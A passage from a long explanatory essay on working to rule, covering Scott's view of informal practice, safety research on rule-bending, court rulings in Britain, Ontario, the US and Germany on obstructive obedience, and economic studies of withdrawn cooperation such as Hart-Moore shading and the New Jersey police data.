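In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott turned observations like these into a general argument. His main subject is large state schemes that failed, such as Soviet collective farming and planned cities, but he uses work-to-rule as evidence. Paris taxi drivers with a grievance can bring traffic to a halt by obeying the whole traffic code. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American equipment maker, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had devised. Scott concludes that formal order is parasitic on informal practices that official plans leave out and cannot create by themselves. East German factories, for example, relied on two kinds of employee who appeared on no official chart, one who could improvise repairs to worn-out machines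 and one who hoarded goods to barter for spare parts.

Scott writes that rules work better when the situation is "cut-and-dried", so planners try to make situations that way. His example is potato growing in the Andes. A traditional farmer works twelve to fifteen scattered plots and chooses varieties to suit each one. Plant breeders start with an ideal variety and ask farmers to make their fields fit it, with set amounts of fertiliser and water at set times. The instructions are accurate for uniform fields, but fields in the Andes are hardly ever uniform, and the new potato usually fails within three or four years. Scott sees assembly lines as a similar kind of simplification that succeeds much more often, though small errors on the aircraft factory's assembly line still added up until bolts would not go in.

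Informal practice looks fairly good in Scott's book because he mostly compares it with planning disasters. Using the tap was also an informal practice. It took skill, mechanics taught it to newcomers, and production depended on it, but it weakened aircraft wings.

### Telling a bad rule from a bad habit

Safety researchers have disagreed about workplace rules for decades. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed the literature from 1986 onwards and found two views. In the first, experts work out the safe method in advance and management imposes it. This view treats rules as limits on fallible people, and breaking them as bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, the workers are the experts. They use rules as a resource, and much of their competence lies in adapting them to circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee.

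The first approach suits novices and the few rules that nobody should ever break, but it gives little help to the shunter with a short coupling. The second describes skilled work better, but under it outsiders struggle to tell good judgement from bad. *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, which applies Hale and Borys's scheme to a working organisation, distinguishes professional deviation from erroneous deviation. Managers may be unable to tell whether their staff know enough to vary a procedure safely or have stopped trusting rules. *The Performance of Work*, a thesis on aircraft maintenance, found that team leaders blamed various factors when work departed from procedure, and differed in how they saw the tension this caused between managers and workers.

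The second approach has become popular under names such as "Safety-II" and "Safety Differently". Cooper (2020) objects in *The Emperor has no clothes* that the approach's main claims are largely untested. The criticism is fair, because showing that experts adapt rules all the time does not show that their adaptations are safe.

Not all rule-bending is safe. In December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, and 35 people died. A technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other. The wire later touched its old terminal and kept the signal from turning red. Anthony Hidden's public inquiry (1989) found that the technician had worked this way for years, that no supervisor had corrected him, and that nobody had made the independent wire count that would have exposed the mistake. He had also had only one day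 off in thirteen weeks. If the signal engineers had worked to rule that autumn, they would have delayed the new signalling but might well have prevented the crash.

After an accident, investigators nearly always find a broken rule, but they would probably find one on an ordinary day as well, so the violation may not have caused the accident. Suppose that staff bend a rule on 9,000 shifts out of 10,000, and that nine accidents happen on those shifts and one on the other 1,000. Nine in ten accidents then follow a violation, although the risk is one in 1,000 on both kinds of shift. If 18 accidents had happened on the 9,000 shifts, the risk would have been twice as high when staff bent the rule. Even then, bending the rule might not be the cause, because people cut corners most on busy shifts, which are riskier anyway. Disasters are also too rare to compare in this way, so it is more practical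 to test what the rule is meant to protect, for instance by putting tapped and untapped nuts on a vibrating rig to see which come loose.

Another test is whether anyone can do the job while obeying the rule, given enough time and staff. The shunters could not, so either the rule or the couplings had to change. The technician at Clapham could have cut back his wire in a minute or so. Secrecy is a weaker sign, because although the receptionists switched the rotation in front of their colleagues and the mechanics hid their taps, which fits how harmful each practice was, the technician hid nothing and nobody stopped him.

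Workers' opinions of a rule are also some evidence of whether it is sound. *Combing One's Hair*, an account of factory life, describes workers who broke many of management's rules as a mark of independence but accepted a ban on combing their hair, because loose hairs could get into the product. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996; a different Borys) argue that employees resent procedures meant to force effort out of them and welcome those that help them master the work. If people who care about the product still ignore a rule, managers have some reason to doubt the rule. But workers can be wrong, particularly about dangers that rarely occur.

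The delay caused by a work-to-rule shows roughly how much time people had been saving by bending the rules, but not what risk they had been taking. The New York air traffic controllers' slowdown in 1968, for instance, could not show whether the customary spacing between aircraft was dangerous. Finding that out required records of near misses.

Sometimes a fault elsewhere in the process leads workers into a bad habit of breaking a good rule. If the mechanics had stopped using their taps, half-finished wings would have piled up and managers would have been tempted to relax the ban. The ban was right, but the mechanics were also right that they could not obey it and still meet the schedule. The remedy was to drill the holes and fix the nuts more accurately earlier on the line, but nobody had much reason to do this while the taps were in use.

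## Whether obeying the rules can be a breach: court rulings since 1972

An employer that relies on its staff to read the rules generously has problems when they start following them exactly. Since 1972, courts in several countries have had to decide whether workers who do this have broken their contracts. The leading English decision is *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*.

### The railway case

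In April 1972 ASLEF, the train drivers' union, and two other rail unions were in dispute with the British Railways Board over pay. They told their members to work strictly to the rule book and to refuse overtime, Sunday work and rest-day work. The government wanted to force a ballot, hoping the men would accept the Board's offer. Because this was not a full strike, the Industrial Relations Act 1971 allowed a forced ballot only if the workers were acting together in breach of their contracts. Doorey recounts that the unions asked how anyone could break a contract by following the employer's own rules.

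On 2 May, according to Hansard (1972), an MP asked whether the government would legislate against working to rule and go-slows. The employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, replied that he saw no present need. On 19 May, in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, all three Court of Appeal judges found that the work-to-rule was a breach of contract, though for different reasons. According to a summary of the case, the court regarded the rule book as a guide to how the men should do their work, not as part of the contract, so obeying it was not a complete defence.

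Lord Denning gave two separate reasons. The first was that the men had read the rules unreasonably. He held that rules in a large book must fit with one another, and that people should read them as the railway had always applied them, which let the trains run efficiently and safely. A driver who took far too long examining his engine had read the rule unreasonably, and acting on that reading was a breach. The drivers had also ignored the rule about preventing avoidable delay.

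Denning's second reason was about purpose. In his example, a man hired to drive someone to the station goes slowly so that the passenger misses the train. He has driven to the station, as agreed, but has made the journey worthless. Denning thought the same of railwaymen who acted together to produce chaos, and he did not accept "I am only obeying the rule book" as an excuse.

Lord Justice Buckley was willing to assume that the men had kept every express term of their contracts. But the Board had hired them to run a railway as a business, and an employee who deliberately defeats that purpose breaks an implied term, an unwritten one that a court treats as part of the contract. Buckley added that the employer could not use this term to demand excess hours or an unsafe system of work.

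Lord Justice Roskill took more seriously the unions' argument that their members had only withdrawn their goodwill. He agreed that people can perform a contract properly without goodwill, and can break one despite the best intentions. But he doubted that the line between withdrawing goodwill and breaking a contract was as clear in practice as the unions' barrister claimed, because someone working without goodwill can easily slip into breach. In his view, employees implicitly agree not to carry out instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the system.

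These reasons can lead to different results, for example when a rule is exact. In 1905 an Italian driver refused to leave until his pressure gauge reached five, as the regulations required. Under Denning's first reason, he would be in breach only if long custom had relaxed the number. Under Denning's second reason or Buckley's, he would clearly be in breach, because he wanted the delay. A nervous new driver who took too long over his engine would be in breach only under Denning's first reason.

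The court condemned only part of the campaign. The men had no duty to work on Sundays or rest days, so they could refuse, even if they did it to be obstructive. But they had a limited duty to work nine hours instead of eight when the roster called for it, and refusing to do so was a breach. The government got its ballot, but the railwaymen voted by more than five to one for further action. The dispute ended in June with a higher pay offer.

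### The objection to judging by motive

Doorey objects that Denning's reasoning makes the same conduct lawful or unlawful depending on the workers' motive. He adds that the court put the employer's economic interests first and ignored that the workers were pursuing their own. English judges had often refused to consider motive. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, in *Uncivil Obedience* (2015), an article on protest by conspicuous obedience to the law, quote Lord Halsbury in an 1895 case about a landowner who had diverted underground water from Bradford's supply, apparently to make the city buy him out. Halsbury held that if the act was lawful, the man had a right to do it "however ill the motive might be".

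A fairly good reply is that the landowner owed Bradford nothing, whereas the railwaymen had agreed to work for the Board and were drawing wages from it. They could still pursue their own interests by refusing optional work, or by striking and losing their pay. But in Denning's view, they could not take the pay while making the work useless. His first reason also does not depend on motive, since a court can judge whether thirty minutes was a reasonable time to inspect an engine without asking what the driver hoped would happen.

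The ruling is weaker where it relies on custom. If managers let staff hurry through a check for years, the hurried check becomes the reasonable reading of the rule, and staff who go back to the full check risk being in breach. Denning assumed, perhaps rightly, that customary practice on the railway was safe, but the aircraft mechanics' use of the forbidden tap was also customary. Buckley's exception for unsafe work better protects a worker who can point to a real hazard.

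### Britain from Ticehurst to 2026

In *Ticehurst v British Telecommunications* (1992), the Court of Appeal extended the 1972 reasoning from train drivers, who have a rule book, to managers, who mostly rely on discretion. Mrs Ticehurst supervised other staff at the telephone company, and her union had asked its members to withdraw their goodwill. When she refused to sign an undertaking to work normally, the company sent her home without pay. She sued for her wages and lost. The court held that a manager must use her discretion honestly in the employer's interests. She breaks her contract if she makes an otherwise permitted choice in order to cause as much inconvenience as possible. The employer need not wait for the disruption to happen or pay for partial performance that it has refused to accept.

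Doorey's objection has more force here than in the railway case. A supervisor might have two sensible ways to allocate repairs and pick the slower one. She has no rule to read unreasonably, and the choice may be ordinary, so only her purpose can make it a breach. The employer has to prove that purpose, which is easier when a union has sent out written instructions than when one resentful manager acts alone.

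*Burgess v Stevedoring Services* (2002) limited this line of cases. The dockers' union in Hamilton, Bermuda, organised the overtime gangs, and a docker had to work overtime only once he was in one. When the union imposed an overtime ban, the company obtained an injunction. After a Bermudian judge upheld it, The Royal Gazette's *Burgess slams overtime ban ruling* reported the defiant reply that no judge could tell people to leave their children unattended. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, ruled for the union. Lord Hoffmann held that workers who refuse to do something outside their contracts do not need a good reason, or "any reason at all". Thompsons, a trade union law firm, welcomed the result but warned that English courts might confine it to Bermuda's unusual gang system. The answer might have been different if the union had assigned men to gangs and they had then refused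 to work.

The English judge Mr Justice Jay nevertheless followed Hoffmann in the High Court of Justice's *Ministry of Justice v The Prison Officers' Association* (2017), which describes a prison service that had lost almost a third of its officers between 2010 and 2015. The union had told members to give up voluntary roles outside the standard job description, such as first aider, hostage negotiator and assessor of prisoners at risk of suicide. The ministry argued, following Denning, that giving up these roles to cause disruption was itself a breach. Jay rejected this and held that where a task was voluntary, the officers' motives "could be good, bad or indifferent", according to Old Square Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Ministry of Justice v The Prison Officers' Association* (2017).

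The union still lost, because a 1994 statute forbids anyone to induce a prison officer to withhold "services as a prison officer", and Jay read this as covering voluntary services too. Old Square Chambers, whose barristers had acted for the union, pointed out the odd result that an officer may stop volunteering without penalty, but a union, spouse or friend who suggests it breaks the law. This is easier to accept when the service in question is assessing suicide risk, and Jay also found that the union's instruction was likely to endanger people.

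The law in England and Wales in 2026 still rests on these cases. Workers can breach their contracts by performing their duties obstructively, but not by refusing work outside the contract. A union that organises obstructive performance therefore induces its members to break their contracts, and it needs a ballot and formal notice to protect itself from being sued. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this easier but did not change the test for breach. Since February 2026, unions have had to give ten days' notice instead of fourteen, and a successful ballot has lasted twelve months instead of six. Workers who refuse voluntary tasks can still face legal consequences, because "industrial action" can cover more than breach of contract. In *Power Packing Casemakers v Faust* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that employees who refused voluntary overtime to press a pay claim had taken industrial action,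 which under the law at the time stopped them from claiming unfair dismissal.

### Ontario and the United States

Under Ontario's Labour Relations Act, working to rule can be a strike even if it breaches no contract. The Act's definition of a strike, which Doorey quotes, includes any concerted activity "designed to restrict or limit output". Toronto's transit drivers are therefore on strike if they agree to follow every rule in order to slow the service down. Workers who may not strike may not work to rule either, and the labour board or a court can order them to stop. This is simpler than the English approach, but the outcome depends on what the workers intended.

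In the United States, much depends on whether a customary task has become part of the job. Massachusetts forbids public employees to strike, and its definition of a strike includes giving up some of one's duties. In the autumn of 1978, teachers in the town of Lenox, who had no new contract, announced that they would mark papers, plan lessons and meet parents only during the school day. In *Lenox Education Association v. Labor Relations Commission* (1984), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that this would be a strike. The contract did not mention marking at home, but no contract can list every duty, and the court quoted the commission's remark that a firefighter's contract may not even mention fighting fires. The court held that the teachers' customary practices as a group were part of their contract unless it expressly excluded them.

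The teachers argued that the contract excluded evening work because it stated when the working day ended. The court replied that the clause only fixed how long they had to be in the building. But the court let them drop tasks that only one of them had taken on, so Bonnie Carnevale could stop sending parents a monthly newsletter and Donna Donovan could postpone a coffee hour. The school authorities had acted unlawfully in disciplining the two women over these extras, so the teachers' association had formally won before it went to court. It appealed only because it disliked the reasoning about marking.

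Five years later, workers at a Californian cement plant won a case that looks like the opposite of Lenox. Their contract required maintenance workers to supply basic hand tools and the company to supply the rest, but some had long brought in their own larger tools anyway. During a dispute in 1984 they stopped, and the company told supervisors to send them home with the words "No tools, no work." In *Riverside Cement Company* (1989), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees labour relations in most private firms, ordered the company to compensate 33 workers for lost pay. Bringing the tools had been voluntary, so workers could stop doing it together without being on a partial strike.

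Bulman-Pozen and Pozen cite the two decisions as pointing in different directions, but the facts explain much of the difference. Lenox teachers generally marked papers at home, whereas only some of the cement workers had brought extra tools, and the company had never punished those who didn't. Both decisions allow custom to become an implied duty, and both protect workers who withdraw a personal favour. Workers can therefore come to owe a duty their employer never wrote down if they all perform the same favour for long enough. This gives a union a reason to object to a favour early, or to have the contract state that it is voluntary.

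Even if the law protects a work-to-rule, the employer may be allowed to respond with a lockout. The NLRB's *Central Illinois Public Service Company* (1998) concerned electricity and gas workers who had decided against a strike in 1993, partly because the company could have permanently replaced them. Instead, they refused voluntary overtime, followed every safety rule and told customers of their right to an annual meter check. The company locked them out, in one union's case from 20 May to 25 August. The board assumed, without deciding, that the workers' tactics were lawful, and held that the lockout was lawful too because an employer may also apply economic pressure during bargaining.

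The distinction between compulsory and voluntary work may matter less where public safety is at stake. Health workers' unions must give ten days' notice of a "concerted refusal to work", and the NLRB's *NY State Nurses Assn* applied this requirement to hospital nurses who declined to volunteer for overtime at their union's request. As with the English prison officers, the employer first asked for volunteers but could make the work compulsory when staff ran short.

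In 2023, Massachusetts was still deciding which duties teachers owe their employers. *Ruling on Strike Petition and Interim Order* (2023), from the state's employment relations board (CERB), dealt with a complaint that teachers in Newton had boycotted an event on the first day of the school year. The Massachusetts Teachers Association objected that the case had upset a long-established precedent on such boycotts, but welcomed the board's finding that teachers who sat silently through meetings with administrators were engaged in protected activity.

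### Who pays: the West German controllers

Neither the British railwaymen nor the Lenox teachers faced a claim for damages in these cases. West Germany's air traffic controllers fared worse. They were civil servants and could not strike. From the end of May to late November 1973, they slowed traffic by what Germans call *Dienst nach Vorschrift* (service by the book). In practice, they handled aircraft slowly and took a good deal of sick leave.

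German civil servants owed the state full devotion to their work, a standard that deliberate slowness could hardly meet. In 1977 the Federal Court of Justice held that the controllers had breached their official duties and that the state, which is liable under German law for its officials' misconduct towards outsiders, had to compensate a travel company for its losses. In 1978 the court held the controllers' association liable to the state. The rulings allowed tour operators to sue and made such a campaign a serious risk for any association with money. The damages could far exceed the wages that a striker gives up, even though the controllers had all stayed at work or reported sick.

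### What rule-makers can do

Courts usually decide cases after the disruption has begun, but someone drafting a rule can try to prevent it, for instance by writing a standard instead of a specific rule. In April 1993, some Californian motorists protested against the 55-mile-an-hour limit by driving at exactly that speed, which infuriated the drivers behind them, and the police could do little. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen note that a law requiring a safe speed would presumably have left the motorists nothing to protest about. They also think that employees told to work in a "timely and efficient manner" could hardly work to rule.

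Standards can be gamed too. The British engine check was already a standard, and the drivers stretched it for weeks. The court could still find afterwards that they had taken too long, but this left honest drivers unsure of the limit and let supervisors and judges set it. A standard can also become a rule in practice. If motorists learn that the police treat anything under 65 in dry weather as safe, the next protesters can drive at 64.

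Keeping the exact rule and backing it with a general duty, such as a duty to act in good faith, preserves more certainty, because most people can follow the rule without thinking about the duty. A motorist who pays a toll in pennies to block the road has paid the toll, but may have committed a public nuisance in some American states. But such broad offences also give the police power over much besides tolls. A general duty in an employment contract gives similar power to managers, who are a party to the dispute.

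Judges and officials can also interpret a rule by its purpose without changing its wording. The Boyters, an American couple, protested against a tax penalty on marriage by divorcing before the end of the year, when their marital status for tax was determined, and then remarrying. In 1981 an appeals court suggested that the divorces might be shams for tax purposes even if they were valid under Maryland law. The couple divorced once more and stayed divorced. Interpreting rules by their purpose requires no new legislation, but people discover only in court that they have broken a rule they followed to the letter.

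Many legal systems on the European continent have a more general remedy, the doctrine of abuse of right. In its narrow form, it covers acts done only to cause harm, such as building a high fence purely to darken a neighbour's house. The German Civil Code has a rule like this. Such a rule would rarely apply to a work-to-rule, because the workers cause harm only as a means to higher pay or shorter hours. Broader versions also cover using a right contrary to its normal function, or causing harm out of proportion to one's interest in using it. Nineteenth-century European courts used the normal-function test against strikers.

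A broad doctrine of abuse of rights can cover tricks nobody foresaw, which makes it the most flexible of these remedies and the hardest to predict. Even experienced lawyers have struggled to say what makes the use of a right abusive. The doctrine also leaves judges to decide what a right is normally for, which in a labour dispute is close to deciding who should win. Common-law countries such as England have no such general doctrine, but they get some of the same effect from good faith, nuisance and equity. Judges developed equity to deal with people who exploit the letter of other rules.

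The opposite approach is to write a narrower rule. Under Britain's Coinage Act of 1971, bronze coins are legal tender only up to 20 pence. Someone who tries to settle a £200 tax bill in pennies has left £199.80 unpaid, and no official has to judge whether the protest was reasonable. This approach keeps the law certain and adds almost no discretion, but it stops only the trick the drafter thought of. It also affects people who mean no harm, such as a child who empties a piggy bank at a sweet shop.

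The Railways Board could have narrowed its engine rule in the same way, by listing twelve fittings and allowing five minutes to check them. Drivers in a dispute could not then have prolonged the check. But a driver who heard an odd noise in the fifth minute would have had to choose between obeying the time limit and investigating the noise, unless the Board added an exception for suspected faults, which drivers in a dispute could have exploited by claiming to suspect one. The better rule probably depends on whether a missed fault or a deliberate delay does more harm. A fixed limit suits counting coins, but an engine check needs room for judgement and a court or arbitrator to deal with drivers who abuse it.

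## What withdrawn cooperation costs: economic theory and measurements since 1975

Courts can stop some work-to-rules, but they cannot make anyone work willingly. When British Telecommunications sent Mrs Ticehurst, a manager, home without pay, it saved her wages but did not get her cooperation. Since the 1970s, economists have treated the inability to compel willing work as a general limit on what contracts can do, and a few have measured the losses when people stop cooperating.

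### Perfunctory and consummate cooperation

In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished perfunctory cooperation, in which people do only what their employer could enforce, from consummate cooperation, in which they use their judgement and initiative to make the work succeed. A receptionist who only tells a caller that he has the wrong department is cooperating perfunctorily. Finding out which department he needs would be consummate cooperation.

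A contract secures only perfunctory cooperation, because a court can enforce only what it can verify. An employer and an employee may both know that the employee has stopped making an effort, but a judge has to rely on evidence such as attendance records, which may be faultless.

Employers could tolerate this if they could easily replace anyone who stopped trying. Williamson, Wachter and Harris (1975), in *Understanding the Employment Relation*, examined jobs where they can't, because workers learn skills that are useful mainly in that job. A mechanic who has worked on the same machines for ten years knows which ones jam in damp weather, while an equally qualified newcomer does not. Her employer depends on this knowledge and cannot hire it elsewhere, so she has leverage because she could withhold it, even if she never says so. Williamson and colleagues argued that collective agreements help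 by reducing bargaining and leaving less room for either side to exploit the other's dependence. But a collective agreement usually comes with a union, which can ask all the workers to withdraw their cooperation at once.

### Why people stop cooperating

Williamson's distinction does not explain why most people cooperate fully most of the time, or what makes them stop. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) proposed that people judge how well they have been treated by comparing what they get with what their contract allowed. Their model describes a buyer and a seller, such as a man and the caterer he hires for his daughter's wedding, but it could equally describe an employer and an employee.

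Six months before a wedding, the host can choose among many caterers, and the caterer among many weddings. A week before, neither can easily find anyone else. They therefore sign a contract while both have alternatives, and settle the remaining details once they depend on each other. A judge could later establish whether the caterer had served food, but not whether the cake was good or the host was friendly to the caterer's staff.

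Hart and Moore assume that doing these unenforceable things well is about as burdensome as doing them badly, so people do them well as long as they feel they are getting what they are entitled to. If the contract allows only one outcome, both sides get what they expected. If it allows several, each side tends to feel entitled to the one that suits it best, and somebody will be disappointed. The disappointed party then "shades", or lowers the quality of its performance without breaking the contract. The caterer might skimp on the cake or refuse to discuss a last-minute worry, and the host might quibble or pay late. Hart and Moore list working to rule as another form of shading.

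Suppose the catering is worth 100 to the host and costs the caterer nothing. They have left the price open, and a week before the wedding they settle on 50. The host could have hoped to pay 0 and the caterer to receive 100, so each is disappointed by 50. Hart and Moore use θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, for the harm people do in return for each unit of disappointment. If θ is 0.2, each side does 10 worth of harm to the other. Each ends up with 40 instead of 50, and 20 of the 100 is lost.

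Paying the caterer more does not help. At a price of 70, her disappointment falls to 30, but the host's rises to 70. Her shading now costs him 6 and his costs her 14, so the total loss is still 20. They cannot pay each other not to shade, because no court could tell whether they had kept the bargain. But if they had fixed the price at 50 six months earlier, neither would have expected anything better, and none of the 100 would have been lost. Almost any fixed price would work, provided competition at the time made it look like the going rate.

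The host could also hold back a bonus until after the wedding, but he would be tempted to claim that the service was poor, and a tip that everyone pays regardless of service encourages little extra effort. Tying the bonus to a measured score would avoid a dispute over quality but give the caterer a reason to game the score.

Fixing the price has a drawback when circumstances change. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, the value and the cost vary and either side may refuse to trade. The table shows the two sides' combined gain when θ is 0.5.

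| Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Joint gain, price fixed at 9 | Joint gain, price from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 (no trade) | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 19.5 |

At a fixed price of 9, a seller whose costs are 10 refuses to supply. Allowing any price from 9 to 10 lets that trade go ahead. But in the bottom row the buyer pays 9 when the contract allowed 10, so the seller is disappointed by 1 and shades by 0.5. Flexibility is therefore worth having only if circumstances change often enough to make up for the resentment it causes. If the three rows occur 10, 10 and 80 per cent of the time, the flexible contract is better, with an average gain of 17.5 against 16.9. If they occur 18, 2 and 80 per cent of the time, the fixed price is slightly better, at 17.6 against 17.4.

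Hart and Moore use the same reasoning to explain why an ordinary job fixes the wage but lets the employer choose the tasks. Every extra pound of wages is a gain to one side and a loss to the other, so leaving the wage open only causes arguments. The choice of task often matters a lot to the employer and little to the employee. Suppose a host hires a musician and will choose between Bach and Shostakovich on the night. The right composer is worth 20 more to the host than the other, but takes the musician extra effort worth 5. With θ at 0.5, letting the host choose causes shading worth 2.5. If they named the composer months ahead, they would be wrong half the time and lose 15 whenever they were, or 7.5 on average. If every detail of the work were fixed, resentful workers would also know the least they could do, as they did at Gouldner's gypsum plant.

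The model fits workers who withhold extras, but not a train driver who spends half an hour inspecting his engine. Even workers who only withhold extras have a different motive from Hart and Moore's caterer. She shades because she is annoyed, after the price has been settled, and gains only relief. A union works to rule to get better terms and stops when it has them.

Hart and Moore also concede that their assumptions are strong and that no existing experiment supported them exactly. People also compare their contracts with other people's. A worker who was content with her pay may resent it when her employer hires a less skilled colleague at a higher wage, so a fixed wage can cause the grievance it was supposed to prevent.

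### Shading with the terms already settled

If people shade out of disappointment, they should do so even when they can no longer improve their terms. Researchers have tested this with students in a laboratory and with police officers. Both tests measured reduced effort or deliberate damage, and neither involved anyone following a rule too literally.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory with a trading game in which 328 students in Zurich earned real money. Over 15 rounds, buyers chose between a rigid contract, with a single price, and a flexible one, which let them pick a price later from a range up to 140. Two sellers then competed for the contracts in an auction, which set the rigid price or the bottom of the flexible range. The bidding started at 35 and rose until a seller accepted.

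After the auction, each contract had an 80 per cent chance of low production costs (20) and a 20 per cent chance of high ones (80). Rigid prices were too low to cover high costs, so if costs were high under a rigid contract, the two sides did not trade and each received 10. When they traded, the seller delivered either normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller who chose it gave up 5 to make the buyer 40 worse off. Purely selfish sellers would never do this, and purely selfish buyers who knew that would always choose the flexible contract.

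When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94 per cent of rigid contracts but only 75 per cent of flexible ones, even though buyers paid more under flexible contracts, an average of 51 against 41. Of the 68 sellers in the main version of the game, 27 never delivered low quality and another 24 delivered it only under flexible contracts. Buyers earned 77.9 per round from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones, and the share of contracts that were rigid rose from 38 per cent at the start to 56 per cent at the end.

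Sellers, though, earned more under flexible contracts, 27.2 against 18.1 under rigid ones. Buyers' and sellers' combined earnings were about 96 under either contract. Shading and its costs cancelled roughly all the benefit of being able to trade when costs were high, but they did not make flexible contracts worse for the pair. The rigid contract attracted buyers mostly because it let them pay less without annoying sellers.

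Two variations make it more likely that the contract itself affected how sellers felt. In one, Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the flexible price range from 140 to 95, which was also the lowest price a buyer could offer when costs were high. Sellers with high costs now received slightly less than before, but they could not have hoped for more, and normal quality rose from 70 to 95 per cent. In the other, a random device set the prices instead of an auction. The prices came from the earlier auctions, so sellers were no worse off, yet normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent. Sellers apparently tolerated a low price more readily when other sellers had bid it down.

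Sellers under rigid contracts had the worst deal but retaliated least, which counts against the simpler view that people retaliate whenever the other side gets a much bigger share. In a later experiment, reported in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that the main effect persisted when the two sides could make informal promises or renegotiate.

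The size of the effect is harder to apply to a workplace. The players were anonymous and met new partners every round, so they had no reputations to protect, whereas the aircraft mechanics did when they used their taps. Sellers could choose between only two levels of quality. Fehr and colleagues also chose the odds and the damage, and they point out that other values would have made flexible contracts more profitable. For instance, if high costs had been likely, a contract that forbids trade when costs are high would have looked like a poor choice.

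Police officers in New Jersey could not lawfully strike, so when pay talks failed, the union and the employer each gave an arbitrator a final offer, and the arbitrator had to choose one. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, compared the number of crimes that police cleared (solved by arrest) before and after 383 of these rulings from 1978 onwards. Unions asked for rises of 7.7 per cent on average and employers offered 6.1, so most disputes were over one or two percentage points. Unions won about two-thirds of them. Clearance rates had been similar in the towns where police won and the towns where they lost, which makes the comparison fairly trustworthy.

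Police cleared about 6 more crimes a month per 100,000 residents after a win and almost 10 fewer after a loss. The gap between the two groups of towns widened by 12 per cent of the average clearance rate. It took a few months to appear and lasted for about a year, by which time it added up to more than 225 crimes per 100,000 people, or 48 in a town of average size. The difference was in assaults, robberies and property crime, where officers have more choice about how hard to pursue a case. They do not seem to have let up on murder or rape. In towns where the police had lost, people arrested for serious crimes were also less likely to go to prison and served shorter sentences, perhaps because officers gave prosecutors less help.

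Clearances fell more when the award was further below what the union had asked for. Among officers who won, it made no difference how small a rise they had narrowly avoided. Both findings fit disappointment better than bargaining, because slacking off could not change a binding ruling. Tactics may still have played some part, because the contracts lasted about two years and officers who eased off after a loss may have wanted the town to remember it at the next round.

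The 12 per cent figure also overstates how much effort losers withdrew, because some of it came from winners who did more than before. Mas could not tell how clearances would have changed if a dispute had ended with no winner. Only about 9 per cent of expiring police contracts went to arbitration, and relations were probably worse in those towns than elsewhere.

The harm to the public is less certain than the fall in clearances. Reported crime rose by about 5.5 per cent after police losses, but the difference between towns that lost and towns that won was too imprecise to rule out chance. More arrests do not always benefit the public, since an officer can raise the count by arresting people on flimsy grounds. The figures also do not show how officers cut back. They could have refused overtime, called in sick or spent less of each shift looking for offenders, none of which involves following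 rules more closely.

### Cooperation withdrawn to win a dispute

Teachers who work to rule are still bargaining, so they have a reason beyond annoyance to withdraw cooperation. *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?* (Johnson, 2011) used the tests that Ontario children take in Grades 3 and 6, at about ages eight and eleven. Between 1998 and 2004, about 5 per cent of schools had a strike and more than 10 per cent had a work-to-rule. Johnson defines a work-to-rule as teachers withdrawing many activities they normally carried out, so this is again about withheld extras rather than rules applied to the letter.

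Johnson found substantially lower results in schools that had been through a work-to-rule. In Grade 3 the drop was largest at disadvantaged schools, and in Grade 6 at advantaged ones. This reversal is odd, because if children lost out when teachers stopped giving extra help, those with the least help at home should have suffered most in both grades. One guess is that older children at advantaged schools had been getting more of whatever teachers withdrew.

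The pattern is simpler for strikes. *Disadvantaged students suffer from school strikes* (Johnson, 2020) reports that a ten-day strike lowered the share of Grade 6 pupils who reached the provincial standard in mathematics by 4.1 percentage points at a school where only 7 per cent of parents had some university education, and by 2.6 points where 12 per cent did. Children had no lessons during these strikes, so the figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a work-to-rule, when teachers still teach.

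Schools in dispute may also differ from other schools in ways that affect test results. A school board short of money, for example, might have both angry teachers and large classes. *Industrial Actions in Schools* (Baker, 2011) raises this objection to studies that compare schools with and without strikes at a single point in time, including an earlier one by Johnson. Baker instead followed each year group from Grade 3 to Grade 6 and compared how much its scores changed. Strikes in Grade 5 or 6 reduced the gain in mathematics by 29 per cent of the standard deviation in average scores between school year groups. When Baker compared schools at a single point in time, the same strikes had almost no measured effect.

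So in Ontario the simpler comparison seems to have missed much of the harm from strikes. It may also have missed some of the harm from work-to-rules, but Baker did not study those, and the comparison could instead have overstated it. A work-to-rule tends to last longer than a strike and is less visible to parents, so a mild campaign could quite possibly harm pupils as much as a short strike, though these results don't show whether it does.

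A work-to-rule can also disrupt the tests that might have measured its effects. Ontario's elementary teachers began another work-to-rule on 11 May 2015. According to *Working-To-Rule to Protect Our Union, Our Values and Our Profession*, an article in their union's magazine, ETFO Voice, they designed its opening phase to affect pupils and parents as little as possible. They stopped writing comments on report cards and refused to take part in the provincial tests. Four days later the testing office postponed the tests in all public elementary schools for that school year, which the union called an unprecedented victory. The postponement also meant that no one could use 2015 scores to check whether the campaign had affected pupils as little as intended.

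American Airlines pilots came much closer to working to rule in the railway sense. In early September 2012, a judge allowed the bankrupt airline to set aside the pilots' contract and impose its own terms. Over the following weeks, the airline cancelled hundreds of flights and ran many others late. Managers blamed a surge in maintenance reports from pilots, many made just before departure, and an increase in sick leave. The pilots' union denied organising any of it.

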